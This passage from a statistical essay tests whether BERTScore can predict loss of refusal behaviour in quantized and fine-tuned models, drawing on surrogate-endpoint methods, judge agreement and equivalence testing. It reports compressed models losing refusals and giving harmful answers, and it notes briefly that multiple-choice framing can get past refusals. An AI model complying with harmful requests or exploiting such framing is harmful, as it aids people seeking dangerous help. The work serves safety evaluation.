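
A simple check on any pooled result is to remove one model at a time and recompute it. Banterhearts's table gives the pooled correlation with three of the models left out, and the listed changes are enough to fill in the rest:

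| Model left out | Pooled r |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.49 |
| Phi-2 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.35 |

Leaving out Llama-3.2-1B raises r to 0.49 (p = 0.004). Banterhearts states that no other omission makes the correlation significant, but leaving out Qwen2.5-1.5B gives r = −0.35 (p ≈ 0.045). An analyst could therefore report a significant correlation in either direction by choosing which of these two small models to exclude. Rank correlation gives some protection, since Spearman's coefficient without Llama-3.2-1B is only 0.02.

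The same check works for quantization levels. Without the six Q2_K checkpoints, r falls from 0.12 to −0.20. Without AWQ it is 0.26, and without GPTQ it is 0.31.

Removing one level at a time can miss a large effect when two levels behave alike. AWQ and GPTQ affected most models similarly, so removing only one leaves the other to keep the correlation low. Removing both raises r to 0.70 over the remaining 34 GGUF checkpoints. That figure is no more trustworthy, because also removing the Q2_K versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B changes r to −0.39.

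A few extreme checkpoints are enough to explain why the pooled correlation is unstable, so the instability does not confirm Simpson's paradox, as Banterhearts claims it does. It is still a good reason not to rely on the pooled value.

### The test a proxy has to pass

In practice, a team has measured how much quantization changed a new model's quality score and wants to know how much the refusal rate changed. None of these correlations provides that estimate. A proxy has to predict the change in refusal rate for a model that wasn't used to build the proxy, with a prediction interval narrow enough to act on.

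Medicine has dealt with the same problem for decades. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, usually because it is available sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration approved two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, but both proved harmful. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) cites this case as a warning and proposes a way to test surrogates.

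Buyse and colleagues separate two kinds of association and require both. At the individual level, patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the true outcome. At the trial level, treatments that have a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the true outcome. The individual-level association is like better models refusing more, and the trial-level association is like a change in quality predicting a change in refusals. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (2025) reports that, in more recent practice, trial-level evidence ranks highest when agencies decide which treatments to fund.

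In the simpler version of their method, let αᵢ be the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i and βᵢ its effect on the true outcome. Across trials, these effects have averages α and β, variances d(aa) and d(bb), and covariance d(ab). If a new trial finds an effect α₀ on the surrogate, then

predicted effect on the true outcome = β + (d(ab)/d(aa)) × (α₀ − α)

variance around that prediction = d(bb) − d(ab)²/d(aa)

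The trial-level R² is d(ab)²/(d(aa) × d(bb)), the share of the variation in effects on the true endpoint that effects on the surrogate explain. The prediction interval must also account for the uncertainty in all the estimated quantities.

Buyse and colleagues tried this on four trials in advanced ovarian cancer, to test whether time to progression could stand in for survival. Four trials were too few, so they divided the two largest by treatment centre to get 50 units. The R² was 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level, and they accepted the surrogate. They also used the two large trials to predict the effects on the logarithm of survival time in the two small ones. The predicted effects were 0.17 and 0.10, and the observed effects were 0.14 and 0.03. Even with such a good surrogate, none of the predictions they listed differed significantly from zero.

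Their second example was an eye disease, with vision at six months as a surrogate for vision at one year. The trial-level R² was 0.69 and the individual-level R² was 0.48, and they rejected the surrogate. An R² of 0.69 corresponds to a correlation of 0.83, which many studies of language models would report as strong.

Kadadekar's audit comes closest to this design if GPTQ is the treatment and each model is a trial. Changes in both BERTScore and refusal are available for five of the six models. Across those five, the R² between the two changes is 0.07, and the fitted slope is negative.

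We can also use all 41 checkpoints and predict each model's refusal changes from the other five models. For the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose BERTScore rose by 8.5 points, the other models predict a 12-point rise in refusals, with a 95% interval from −21 to +45. Refusals actually fell by 68 points. Across these 41 checkpoints, using the BERTScore change makes the predictions worse. The typical error (the root of the average squared error) is 28 points, compared with 22 points when we ignore quality and predict the average refusal change of the other five models.

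*Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* (2024) describes how to turn such predictions into a rule using the *surrogate threshold effect*, the size of effect on the surrogate beyond which one can assume a real effect on the true outcome. A team could look for the BERTScore change beyond which the prediction interval excludes a 10-point loss of refusals. The pooled line gives no such value, because the interval always extends to a loss of at least about 51 points, however much BERTScore improves.

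An older criterion, proposed by the statistician Ross Prentice in 1989, is easier to check by eye. Once we know the surrogate result, also knowing the treatment should not help us predict the true outcome. In Llama-3.2-3B, BERTScore changed by 0.00 points under GPTQ and by +0.02 at Q6_K, but refusals fell by 20.9 points under GPTQ and rose by 0.9 at Q6_K. The difference in software could explain some of this gap, but not the gap between Q8_0 and Q2_K of the same model, which both ran in Ollama. BERTScore fell by 0.2 points at each, while the refusal rate measured by the phrase-matching program fell by 1.8 points at Q8_0 and rose by 16.4 at Q2_K.

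These failures apply to BERTScore in one audit of six small models. Another quality metric might do better, but testing it properly would take many more models. In simulations, Buyse and colleagues failed to fit their full statistical model in 18% to 56% of runs with ten trials, and in at most 2% with fifty. A comparable study of quantization would therefore need dozens of models, each with its quality and safety measured before and after. Medical researchers keep measuring the true outcome even when they rely on a surrogate, partly because surrogates give little information about harms. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, advise trial teams to consider collecting the true outcome as a secondary outcome, so that later studies can check whether the surrogate still works.

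## How judges and benchmarks create or hide a correlation

Testing BERTScore as a surrogate for refusals assumes that BERTScore measures quality and that the refusal rate measures safety. Both assumptions can fail on damaged models. Judges and classifiers were trained on ordinary text, so they can make more mistakes as a model's answers get stranger. If these mistakes increase as the perturbation gets stronger, they change the shape of the degradation curve and can create or hide a correlation.

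### When a one-letter answer counts as harmful

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four chat models (Llama 1B and 8B, and Qwen 3 4B and 8B) on five harmless datasets. Alpaca contains general instructions, GSM8K contains school math problems, and Science10k contains science questions with written reasoning. The other two datasets require very short answers, a letter for ARC's multiple-choice science questions and true or false for BoolQ's reading questions.

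The researchers trained the models with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices. They tried four LoRA settings (two matrix sizes and two choices of layers) and tested every model after each of five epochs, for 400 checkpoints in total. Each checkpoint answered 1,840 unsafe questions from four sources, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled the answers as safe or unsafe.

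The table compares some of the original models with the fine-tuned checkpoint that had the highest accuracy on its task.

| Model and training data | Task accuracy, before and after | Answers labelled unsafe, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B, ARC | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% |
| Qwen-8B, ARC | 86.4% → 91.0% | 6.8% → 35.8% |
| Llama-8B, ARC | 76.4% → 85.6% | 5.1% → 6.5% |
| Qwen-4B, BoolQ | 87.2% → 90.1% | 27.0% → 5.2% |
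| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |

In the first row, quality rises while measured safety falls, but the fall may reflect classifier errors. When the researchers read answers from Qwen-4B checkpoints trained on ARC, they found that the models had learned to reply to almost everything, including the safety questions, with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe, although they gave no harmful help. Similarly, when Llama-8B trained on BoolQ was asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, it answered "FALSE", and the classifier labelled that unsafe too.

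The measured coupling for such a checkpoint depends on the quality metric. It is negative if quality means accuracy on ARC, which rose while safety fell, and positive if quality means the ability to write a sensible reply, which fell along with safety. Neither result is evidence that the model became more willing to help with crimes.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the answers to the safety questions. Here perplexity measures how improbable the answers are under GPT-2, a separate, older model. Across the Qwen-4B checkpoints, the share of answers labelled unsafe rose with perplexity, which suggests that the classifier was counting a loss of ability as a loss of safety. High perplexity is a useful warning sign, but it can miss some failures, since an answer that repeats one phrase over and over can have very low perplexity.

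They also suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format of the fine-tuning task, which would test the ARC models on something they can still do. They note other researchers' finding that harmful requests in multiple-choice form can get past a model's refusals. A model that answers only in letters may therefore still be unsafe in ways that open-ended questions can't show.

The same problem affects tests of safety repairs. The researchers tried SafeLoRA, which adjusts the fine-tuned weights to preserve the changes that originally made the model safe. Without SafeLoRA, 48.7% of the answers from Qwen-4B trained on ARC were labelled unsafe, compared with 5.8% for the most accurate SafeLoRA version. Some of that improvement may come from the model writing sentences again, an effect the researchers describe in the Llama models.

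### Refusing, answering safely and choosing a benchmark

Two reasonable definitions of safety can disagree even when the answers are fluent. For the Alpaca models, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard's harmfulness labels with a second evaluator's labels, which record only whether the answer complies with the request. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe general information instead of refusing.

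Harmfulness and compliance scores agreed more closely in larger models. In Llama-1B they often moved in opposite directions, with harmfulness falling between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose. If accuracy improved over the same epochs, it would correlate positively with safety as measured by harmfulness, but negatively with safety as measured by compliance.

The choice of questions can also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. But it gave more harmful answers than the original on 500 requests with clearly harmful intent from BeaverTails. Harmfulness tended to fall on both sets as training continued. A correlation across epochs would hide the disagreement because r does not depend on the baseline level.

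### When gibberish counts as safe

Other instruments have the opposite problem. StrongREJECT, introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. It gives incoherent answers a harm score of zero, the same as refusals. Under its scoring prompt, reprinted in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), the judge must count an answer with no relevant content as a refusal. This makes sense for measuring what an attacker gains, but a model compressed so heavily that it produces only incoherent text will get a perfect safety score.

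A program that searches for refusal phrases counts gibberish as unsafe, since gibberish rarely contains one. The same broken model can therefore look completely unsafe with phrase matching and completely safe with StrongREJECT. When a series of increasing perturbation doses ends in gibberish, phrase matching pushes the correlation between quality and safety up, while StrongREJECT pushes it down.

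The simplest remedy is to give broken text its own label, as Kaya's judge did. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses one label for gibberish and another for answers that are both incoherent and harmful. Researchers must still decide how to treat broken text when they calculate the misalignment rate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned only if a judge gives it at least 50 out of 100 for coherence. At the strongest dose, every coherent answer was misaligned, but the misalignment rate fell because few answers were still coherent.

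If 20 of 100 answers are coherent and all 20 are harmful, the harm rate is 20% among all answers but 100% among coherent ones. The 20% rate describes what users would receive, while the 100% rate is closer to what the model does when it can still produce coherent answers. Reporting the shares of refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately is best, because readers can then calculate either rate.

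Another option is to remove broken answers before judging. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) does this for models that process text by repeating the same layers. Its filter uses two measures of text quality that don't involve the judge, with thresholds that keep 92% to 100% of the unperturbed models' answers. The researchers checked whether the filter had created their result, and found that it made the measured loss of refusal behaviour smaller. Any study that filters answers should run this check, because filters don't remove answers at random.

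Judges also agree with each other less often as text degrades. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), two judges gave the same label to 98.7% of answers from models with light, LoRA-style fine-tuning, but to 93.3% of answers from fully fine-tuned models, whose answers were less fluent.

### Keyword matching against a judge

Kadadekar's audit used both a phrase-matching program and a judge model, Gemma 3 12B. Their results differ most for Mistral 7B. Across its GGUF levels, the program found refusals in 12% to 29% of answers to harmful requests, and the judge in 83% to 93%. Banterhearts explains that Mistral often refuses with phrases such as "I must clarify that I", which the program doesn't recognize.

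This gap distorts the correlation less than its size suggests. If a program misses the same share of refusals at every dose, the measured curve shrinks but r stays the same. Mistral's gap was between 64 and 71 points at every GGUF level, and both instruments measured a loss at Q2_K, 11.4 points by keywords and 8.4 by the judge.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the gap between the program and the judge is 5 to 9 points at the milder levels but 61 points at Q2_K, where the program classed 37% of answers as refusals and the judge classed 98%. The measured drop in refusals at Q2_K is therefore 56.8 points with the program and 2.3 with the judge. Across all models, the two agreed on 84% of openly harmful requests at 16 bits and on 63% at Q2_K.

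Replacing the keyword counts with the judge's changes the correlation for Llama-3.2-1B considerably. Over the same eight quantized checkpoints, the products of the deviations now sum to −571.6, and the squared deviations to 228.5 for BERTScore and 2,410.8 for refusals. This gives r = −571.6/√(228.5 × 2,410.8) = −0.77, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to −0.14. With keywords, r was −0.28 and its interval included zero. The same substitution for the other models gives:

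| Model | r by keywords | r by judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.28 | −0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.46 | −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.61 | −0.64 |
| Phi-2 | −0.69 | −0.62 |

No correlation changes sign, so the split between models does not depend on keyword matching. But for Llama-3.2-1B, most of the evidence that quality and safety fall together disappears. Across the six quantized GGUF levels, r drops from 0.92 to 0.29 because refusals now barely drop at Q2_K. The earlier pattern of refusals collapsing whenever BERTScore moved far in either direction also weakens, from −0.97 to −0.69. The new value of −0.77 depends on the AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints, which ran in different software from the rest.

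The judge may be wrong about Q2_K. Kadadekar describes its labels for these prompts as a choice between refusal and compliance, with no label for broken text. BERTScore had fallen by 9.6 points at this level, so the judge may have counted some incoherent answers as refusals. It may also be right, if the model refused in unusual words that the program missed. Reading a few dozen of the answers would probably show which explanation is correct.

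The correlation is also undefined when a judge's scores don't vary across compression levels. The judge labeled every Llama-3.2-3B response to a harmful request as a refusal at all seven GGUF levels, so the change in refusal rate is zero throughout and r can't be computed. Compression may still have affected this model's safety in ways that harder requests might have revealed.

Human ratings are a better test of automatic evaluators. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers produced with 17 jailbreak methods, then compared each evaluator's ranking of the methods with the human ranking. Phrase matching had a Spearman correlation of −0.39, so it tended to rank methods higher when people ranked them lower. The two versions of StrongREJECT reached 0.85 and 0.90. The raters judged how far each jailbreak had succeeded, not whether the model had refused, and the answers came from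 attacked models rather than compressed ones.

### What a second judge can and cannot confirm

To check that the results didn't depend on one judge, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of them. Because judges who guess will sometimes agree by luck, the paper also gives *Cohen's kappa*, which is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

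A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The overall value was 0.873, with a 95% interval from 0.866 to 0.881. That average includes bias questions, on which the judges almost always agreed. For the two kinds of prompt that make up the refusal rate, agreement was lower:

| Prompts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 98.0% | 0.954 |
| Openly harmful requests | 91.1% | 0.806 |
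| Jailbreak prompts | 86.1% | 0.766 |
| Common misconceptions | 73.8% | 0.624 |

The most common disagreement involved harmful content with disclaimers. Claude labelled 371 answers as compliance that Gemma had labelled as partial refusals. Banterhearts argues that Claude's stricter standard would make the reported safety losses larger. That is true only if such answers are more common after quantization, because a standard that lowers the baseline and quantized models' scores equally doesn't alter the difference between them.

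Kadadekar reports that no hidden-danger checkpoint lost that classification under the second judge. This is reassuring about the large AWQ and GPTQ losses, where refusals fell by an average of 34.5 points by Gemma's labels and 34.4 by Claude's. It is less convincing for the two hidden-danger checkpoints in GGUF format, because the classification uses keyword counts, and by Gemma's labels both checkpoints lost only 3.6 points of refusals, well short of the required 10. Banterhearts also reports that the hidden-danger checkpoints' refusal changes under Claude ranged from −0.9 to −14.1 points. A loss of 0.9 points doesn't meet the rule either, so it is unclear what it means to say that no checkpoint lost the classification.

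As Kadadekar acknowledges, both judges are language models and may make the same mistakes, and no humans labelled the answers. The check also reused the original answers, so it can't detect an effect of the software that generated them. Since it included only 100 answers from each ordinary checkpoint, it had little chance of finding a danger the first judge had missed.

### Scores with a shared ingredient

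StrongREJECT creates a different problem for anyone measuring coupling. A judge records whether the model refused (r = 1 if it did and 0 if not) and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how convincing (c) and how specific (s) it is. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) writes the score for one answer as

S = (1 − r)(c + s − 2)/8

The score runs from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer to 1 for a fully convincing and specific one. Souly and colleagues combined the two parts on purpose, because a model helps an attacker only if it is both willing and able. But the second part is a measure of quality. Consider an invented model that refuses 40% of harmful requests at every dose while its remaining answers become steadily vaguer:

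| Dose | Refusal rate | Ratings c and s | Average S | Safety (1 − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 40% | 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 40% | 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 40% | 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

If the model's answers to ordinary questions get worse at the same rate, quality and safety correlate at exactly −1. Yet the model is no more likely to refuse harmful requests at dose 3 than it was at the start. The correlation comes from the formula, much as the Brier score's correlation with accuracy did in the first section.

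To measure coupling, it is better to analyse r separately from c and s. A low threshold on S can also help. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation* counts any answer with S above 0 as a failure, which gives a constant failure rate of 60% in the example. The paper's stricter threshold of 0.5 gives a rate of 60% at the first three doses and zero at the last, so safety seems to improve suddenly although no sudden change occurred.

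Using one judge to score both quality and safety can create a correlation between the two metrics, even when their formulas have nothing in common. Any habit of the judge that affects both scores, such as a preference for long answers, adds the same error to each. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that this shared error adds its variance to the variance of each metric and to their covariance, which is the numerator of r. If true quality and true safety are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and the shared error has a variance of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If the error raises one score and lowers the other, the correlation is −0.33.

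Kadadekar's audit avoids the most direct form of this problem, because BERTScore and the refusal labels come from different prompts and different instruments.

### How noise shrinks a correlation

Errors that are unrelated to each other have a more predictable effect: they pull r towards zero. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this *attenuation* in 1904. Let R(x) and R(y) be the *reliabilities* of the two metrics, meaning the share of each metric's variance that comes from real differences and not from error. Then

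r(observed) = r(true) × √(R(x) × R(y))

Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* estimates a reliability by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the scores and dividing the result by that variance.

Measurement noise can hide a correlation among mild doses while barely affecting one produced by collapses. Across the five mildest quantized checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the refusal changes have a variance of 7.4, and the sampling error of a refusal rate near 84% has a variance of about 6.1. The reliability of the refusal changes is (7.4 − 6.1)/7.4, or 0.18. If we assume that BERTScore has a reliability of 0.8, even a perfect true correlation would appear as only √(0.18 × 0.8) = 0.38 on average. When all eight checkpoints are included, the three collapses raise the variance of the refusal changes to 506 and their reliability to about 0.98.

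Yule points out in his textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, that more observations don't correct this. Testing more quantization levels would only estimate the shrunken correlation more precisely. Measuring each checkpoint more reliably would help. With four times as many safety prompts, the reliability in the example would rise to 0.47 and the highest expected correlation to 0.61.

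The same limit applies when researchers check a judge against people, so a low correlation with human ratings doesn't necessarily mean the judge is bad. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language-model judges with workers' ratings, averaged by occupation. The reliability of those averages was about 0.093, so even an error-free measure of the underlying opinions would correlate with them at about √0.093, or 0.30.

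With so few checkpoints, it is safer to report the reliabilities next to the uncorrected r than to reverse the formula and divide r by √(R(x) × R(y)). For the five mild checkpoints, the observed r is 0.47, and the corrected value would be 0.47/0.38, or about 1.2, which is impossible for a correlation. The observed correlation is too uncertain, and the reliability estimates may be too low because all the checkpoints answered the same prompts and so share some of their sampling error. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with correcting correlations between people's scores on short questionnaires. Reliabilities that were too low made the corrected correlations too large, and the method cut off any result beyond ±1.

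The formula also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true scores. A judge that makes more errors as the text gets worse violates this assumption, and its errors can make a correlation larger instead of smaller.

### Is BERTScore measuring quality?

The quality metric needs the same scrutiny. When AWQ and GPTQ compressed Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits, its BERTScore rose by more than 8 points and its coherence score in the audit rose by about 18. The change of software could explain these gains, but Banterhearts suggests that the answers may also have become longer and more structured in a way that happened to resemble the reference answers.

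A valid quality metric should at least fall when a model is severely damaged. At Q2_K, the heaviest GGUF compression in the audit, BERTScore fell by 14.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 9.6 in Llama-3.2-1B. But it fell by only 2.1 in Mistral and 0.2 in Llama-3.2-3B, and it rose by 2.4 in Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 in Phi-2. Some of these models may have kept their quality with so few bits, but it is at least as likely that BERTScore failed to detect the loss.

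The mixture of tasks may be part of the reason. In creative writing, a good story needn't resemble the reference, and in multiple-choice questions, a different answer format can change the score even when the model's knowledge stays the same.

If BERTScore fails to detect real damage, some hidden-danger checkpoints may be joint failures, though a team relying on BERTScore would still have approved them. The audit also recorded accuracy, answer length and repetition, but its 36 metric pairs include none of them. Comparing accuracy on the multiple-choice questions before and after compression would be an easy first check of whether the 8-point gain was real.

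## Counting joint and separate failures

A team about to release a compressed model has one checkpoint and one quality result. If that result looks fine, the team needs to know how often safety has failed anyway in similar checkpoints. This is the conditional probability P(safety failed | quality held), which a correlation doesn't provide. The team can estimate it by counting the similar checkpoints where quality held and calculating the fraction of those where safety failed.

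### The two-by-two table

The first step is to decide how large a loss counts as a failure on each metric. Here the limits are 5 points of BERTScore and 10 points of refusals. The second step is to classify every checkpoint on both metrics and count the four combinations. Banterhearts lists both changes for 41 checkpoints besides the baselines, with refusals counted by the phrase-matching program:

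| | Refusals fell by 10 points or more | Refusals held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore fell by 5 points or more | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| BERTScore held | 9 | 28 | 37 |
| Total | 13 | 28 | 41 |

The four joint failures are the Q2_K version of Llama-3.2-1B and the AWQ, GPTQ and Q2_K versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One of the nine separate safety failures, Llama-3.2-3B at Q4_K_M, lost exactly 10.00 points, so counting only losses of more than 10 points would leave eight.

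The third step is to compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if quality and safety failed independently. Quality failed in 4 of 41 checkpoints (9.8%) and safety in 13 of 41 (31.7%). If the two were unrelated, we would expect both to fail in 0.098 × 0.317 = 3.1% of checkpoints, or about 1.3. Both failed in 4, about three times as many. Four checkpoints picked at random would all be among the 13 safety failures only 0.7% of the time. This figure overstates the evidence, however, because three of the four joint failures come from one model.

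The *phi coefficient* summarizes the table in one number. If a is the number of joint failures, b the number where only quality failed, c the number where only safety failed and d the number where neither did, then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The phi coefficient (φ) is the Pearson correlation with each metric coded as 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. Here φ = 112/√(4 × 37 × 13 × 28), or 0.48. This is the highest value possible with 4 quality failures and 13 safety failures, although 0.48 would usually suggest a moderate correlation. Phi can reach 1 only if both metrics fail equally often.

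The rows of the table are more useful for a release decision. All four checkpoints that lost quality also lost safety. Of the 37 that kept their quality, 9 (24%) lost safety, with a 95% interval from 13% to 40% by Wilson's method, which suits small counts. The quality check therefore caught 4 of the 13 safety failures, and passing it lowered the risk of a safety failure only from 32%, the rate among all checkpoints, to 24%.

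Failing the quality check was therefore a warning that safety had been lost too, but passing it gave little assurance of safety. Phi doesn't reflect this difference. If we swapped the 9 and the 0 in the table, phi would still be 0.48, yet every checkpoint that passed the quality check would be safe.

### Adding the last four checkpoints

The table leaves out the AWQ and GPTQ versions of the two 7B models. Both Mistral versions kept their BERTScore, but their refusals fell by more than 10 points. Banterhearts doesn't list the Qwen2.5-7B versions, but we can work out most of their results from the averages for each format. The GPTQ refusal changes average −37.20 points over six models, or −223.2 in total. The five listed models account for −204.5, leaving about −18.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. The same method gives a BERTScore change of about −6.9 under GPTQ and a refusal change of about −14.1 under AWQ.

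The AWQ version's BERTScore changed by about 9 points, judging from its published asymmetry ratio. It must have fallen, because Kadadekar doesn't classify this checkpoint as a hidden danger. At least the GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-7B can't be a hidden danger either, because its BERTScore fell by 7 points, although Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026) labels both versions as hidden dangers.

Across all 45 checkpoints, 6 failed on both quality and safety, none on quality alone, 11 on safety alone and 28 on neither. Phi is 0.50, and 11 of the 39 checkpoints that kept their quality (28%) failed on safety.

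That 28% depends heavily on the mix of methods. All 11 AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints lost at least 10 points of refusals, regardless of quality. Safety failed in all 7 of those that kept their quality, compared with 4 of the 32 GGUF checkpoints that kept theirs. A team with a new AWQ model would therefore be wrong to assume a 28% risk. The method was more informative about safety than the quality score was, although the methods also ran in different software, which may explain some of the difference.

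The judge's labels give a weaker result in both directions. By these labels, the 41 checkpoints with listed values include 2 where both quality and safety failed, 2 where only quality failed, 5 where only safety failed and 32 where neither did, so phi falls to 0.29. Safety failed in 5 of the 37 checkpoints that kept their quality (14%) and in only 2 of the 4 that lost it. The finding that safety always failed when quality did therefore depends on four checkpoints and on how the phrase-matching program treats broken text.

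### The hidden-danger checkpoints

Kadadekar uses the same refusal limit but a stricter quality limit. None of the nine hidden-danger checkpoints lost more than 2 points of BERTScore. A tenth checkpoint counts as a *near-hidden danger*, a category that allows a loss of up to 5 points:

| Checkpoint | BERTScore change | Refusal change, phrase matching | Refusal change, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
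| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | not listed |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | not listed |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral 7B, Q2_K (near) | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

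Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints (64%, Wilson interval 35% to 85%) are hidden dangers, compared with 2 of the 34 compressed GGUF checkpoints. The interval understates the uncertainty because the 11 checkpoints come from six models, and two versions of the same model are likely to behave alike.

Kadadekar argues that these are not threshold artifacts because only one of the listed checkpoints is close to the 10-point limit. This holds for the five largest losses, but Mistral at Q2_K is only 1.4 points past the limit, and Llama-3.2-3B at Q4_K_M is exactly on it. With a BERTScore loss of 0.9 points, the Llama checkpoint meets the written rule and should count as a tenth hidden danger, though the judge found no loss of refusals there. The technical report labels Mistral at Q2_K "near", although the 3-point BERTScore loss it allows would make that checkpoint a full hidden danger too.

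### A stricter quality check doesn't help

A team might be able to avoid hidden dangers by tolerating less quality loss. We can test this on all 45 checkpoints by changing the BERTScore limit while keeping the refusal limit at 10 points.

| Allowed BERTScore loss | Checkpoints that pass | Of these, safety failed |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 points | 42 | 14 (33%) |
| Less than 5 points | 39 | 11 (28%) |
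| Less than 3 points | 38 | 11 (29%) |
| Less than 2 points | 35 | 10 (29%) |
| Less than 1 point | 32 | 9 (28%) |
| None | 18 | 6 (33%) |

Close to 30% of the checkpoints that pass are unsafe, however strict the BERTScore rule is. A team that rejected any drop in BERTScore would discard 27 of the 45 checkpoints, but a third of the remaining 18 would still have lost safety. This strictest rule fails because the checkpoints with the worst refusal losses had some of the largest BERTScore gains.

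Changing the refusal limit has more effect. With the BERTScore limit at 5 points, the number of safety failures that pass the quality check is 12 of 39 if a failure means a 5-point drop in refusals, 6 of 39 if it means a 15-point drop, and 5 of 39 if it means a 20-point drop. How often safety failures pass the quality check therefore depends on how much lost safety a team will accept, and the team should decide that before looking at the results.

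### Showing that nothing important changed

The 28 checkpoints that failed on neither metric may still be less safe than their baselines. Phi-2 refused 129 of the 220 harmful prompts at 16 bits and 119 at Q6_K, a fall of 4.5 percentage points with a standard error of 4.7. The fall is not significant under an ordinary significance test (p = 0.34). But that test assumes no difference until the data show otherwise, so a damaged model can pass more easily when the test set is small or noisy.

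*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. The team first chooses a margin δ, the largest change it could tolerate. It then runs two one-sided tests, one of whether the true change could be as low as −δ and one of whether it could be as high as +δ. If the data reject both possibilities, the team can conclude that the true change lies within the margin. For a measured change D with standard error s, at the 5% level, this requires

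(D + δ)/s > 1.645 and (D − δ)/s < −1.645

Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval around D must lie entirely between −δ and +δ. For Phi-2 at Q6_K, the interval runs from −12.3 to +3.2 points, so the checkpoint fails the test when δ is 10 points. The data don't establish a loss, but they don't rule out a serious one either. For Llama-3.2-1B at Q5_K_M, refusals fell by 1.8 points with a standard error of 2.5, so the interval runs from −5.9 to +2.3. This checkpoint passes when δ is 10 points but fails when δ is 5.

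A team that worries only about lost refusals can drop the second test. The remaining test is what medical researchers call a *non-inferiority test*. The team would still need to check separately that the model hasn't started refusing harmless requests.

Smaller margins require more prompts. If a checkpoint refuses 90% of harmful requests and truly hasn't changed, the margin must be at least 8 points for it to have an 80% chance of passing with 220 prompts. With a 3-point margin, the same chance requires about 1,700 prompts per checkpoint, or fewer with a paired comparison.

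Kadadekar acknowledges that the audit ran no equivalence tests, and expects them to matter mostly for borderline GGUF checkpoints because the AWQ and GPTQ hidden dangers lie "far outside any plausible equivalence band". Whether that holds for Mistral's GPTQ version depends on the margin chosen. The 90% interval for its change in refusal rate runs from about −18 to −6 points, so the rate clearly fell by more than 5 points but may not have fallen by 10.

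### When single answers change and the average doesn't

Each checkpoint in these tables has one average score per metric, and that average can stay the same even when many individual answers change. Suppose a model gives stereotyped answers to 200 of 1,000 questions. Quantizing the model then makes 10% of the other 800 answers stereotyped, which adds 80, and corrects 40% of the original 200, which removes 80. The rate is still 20%, but 160 answers have changed.

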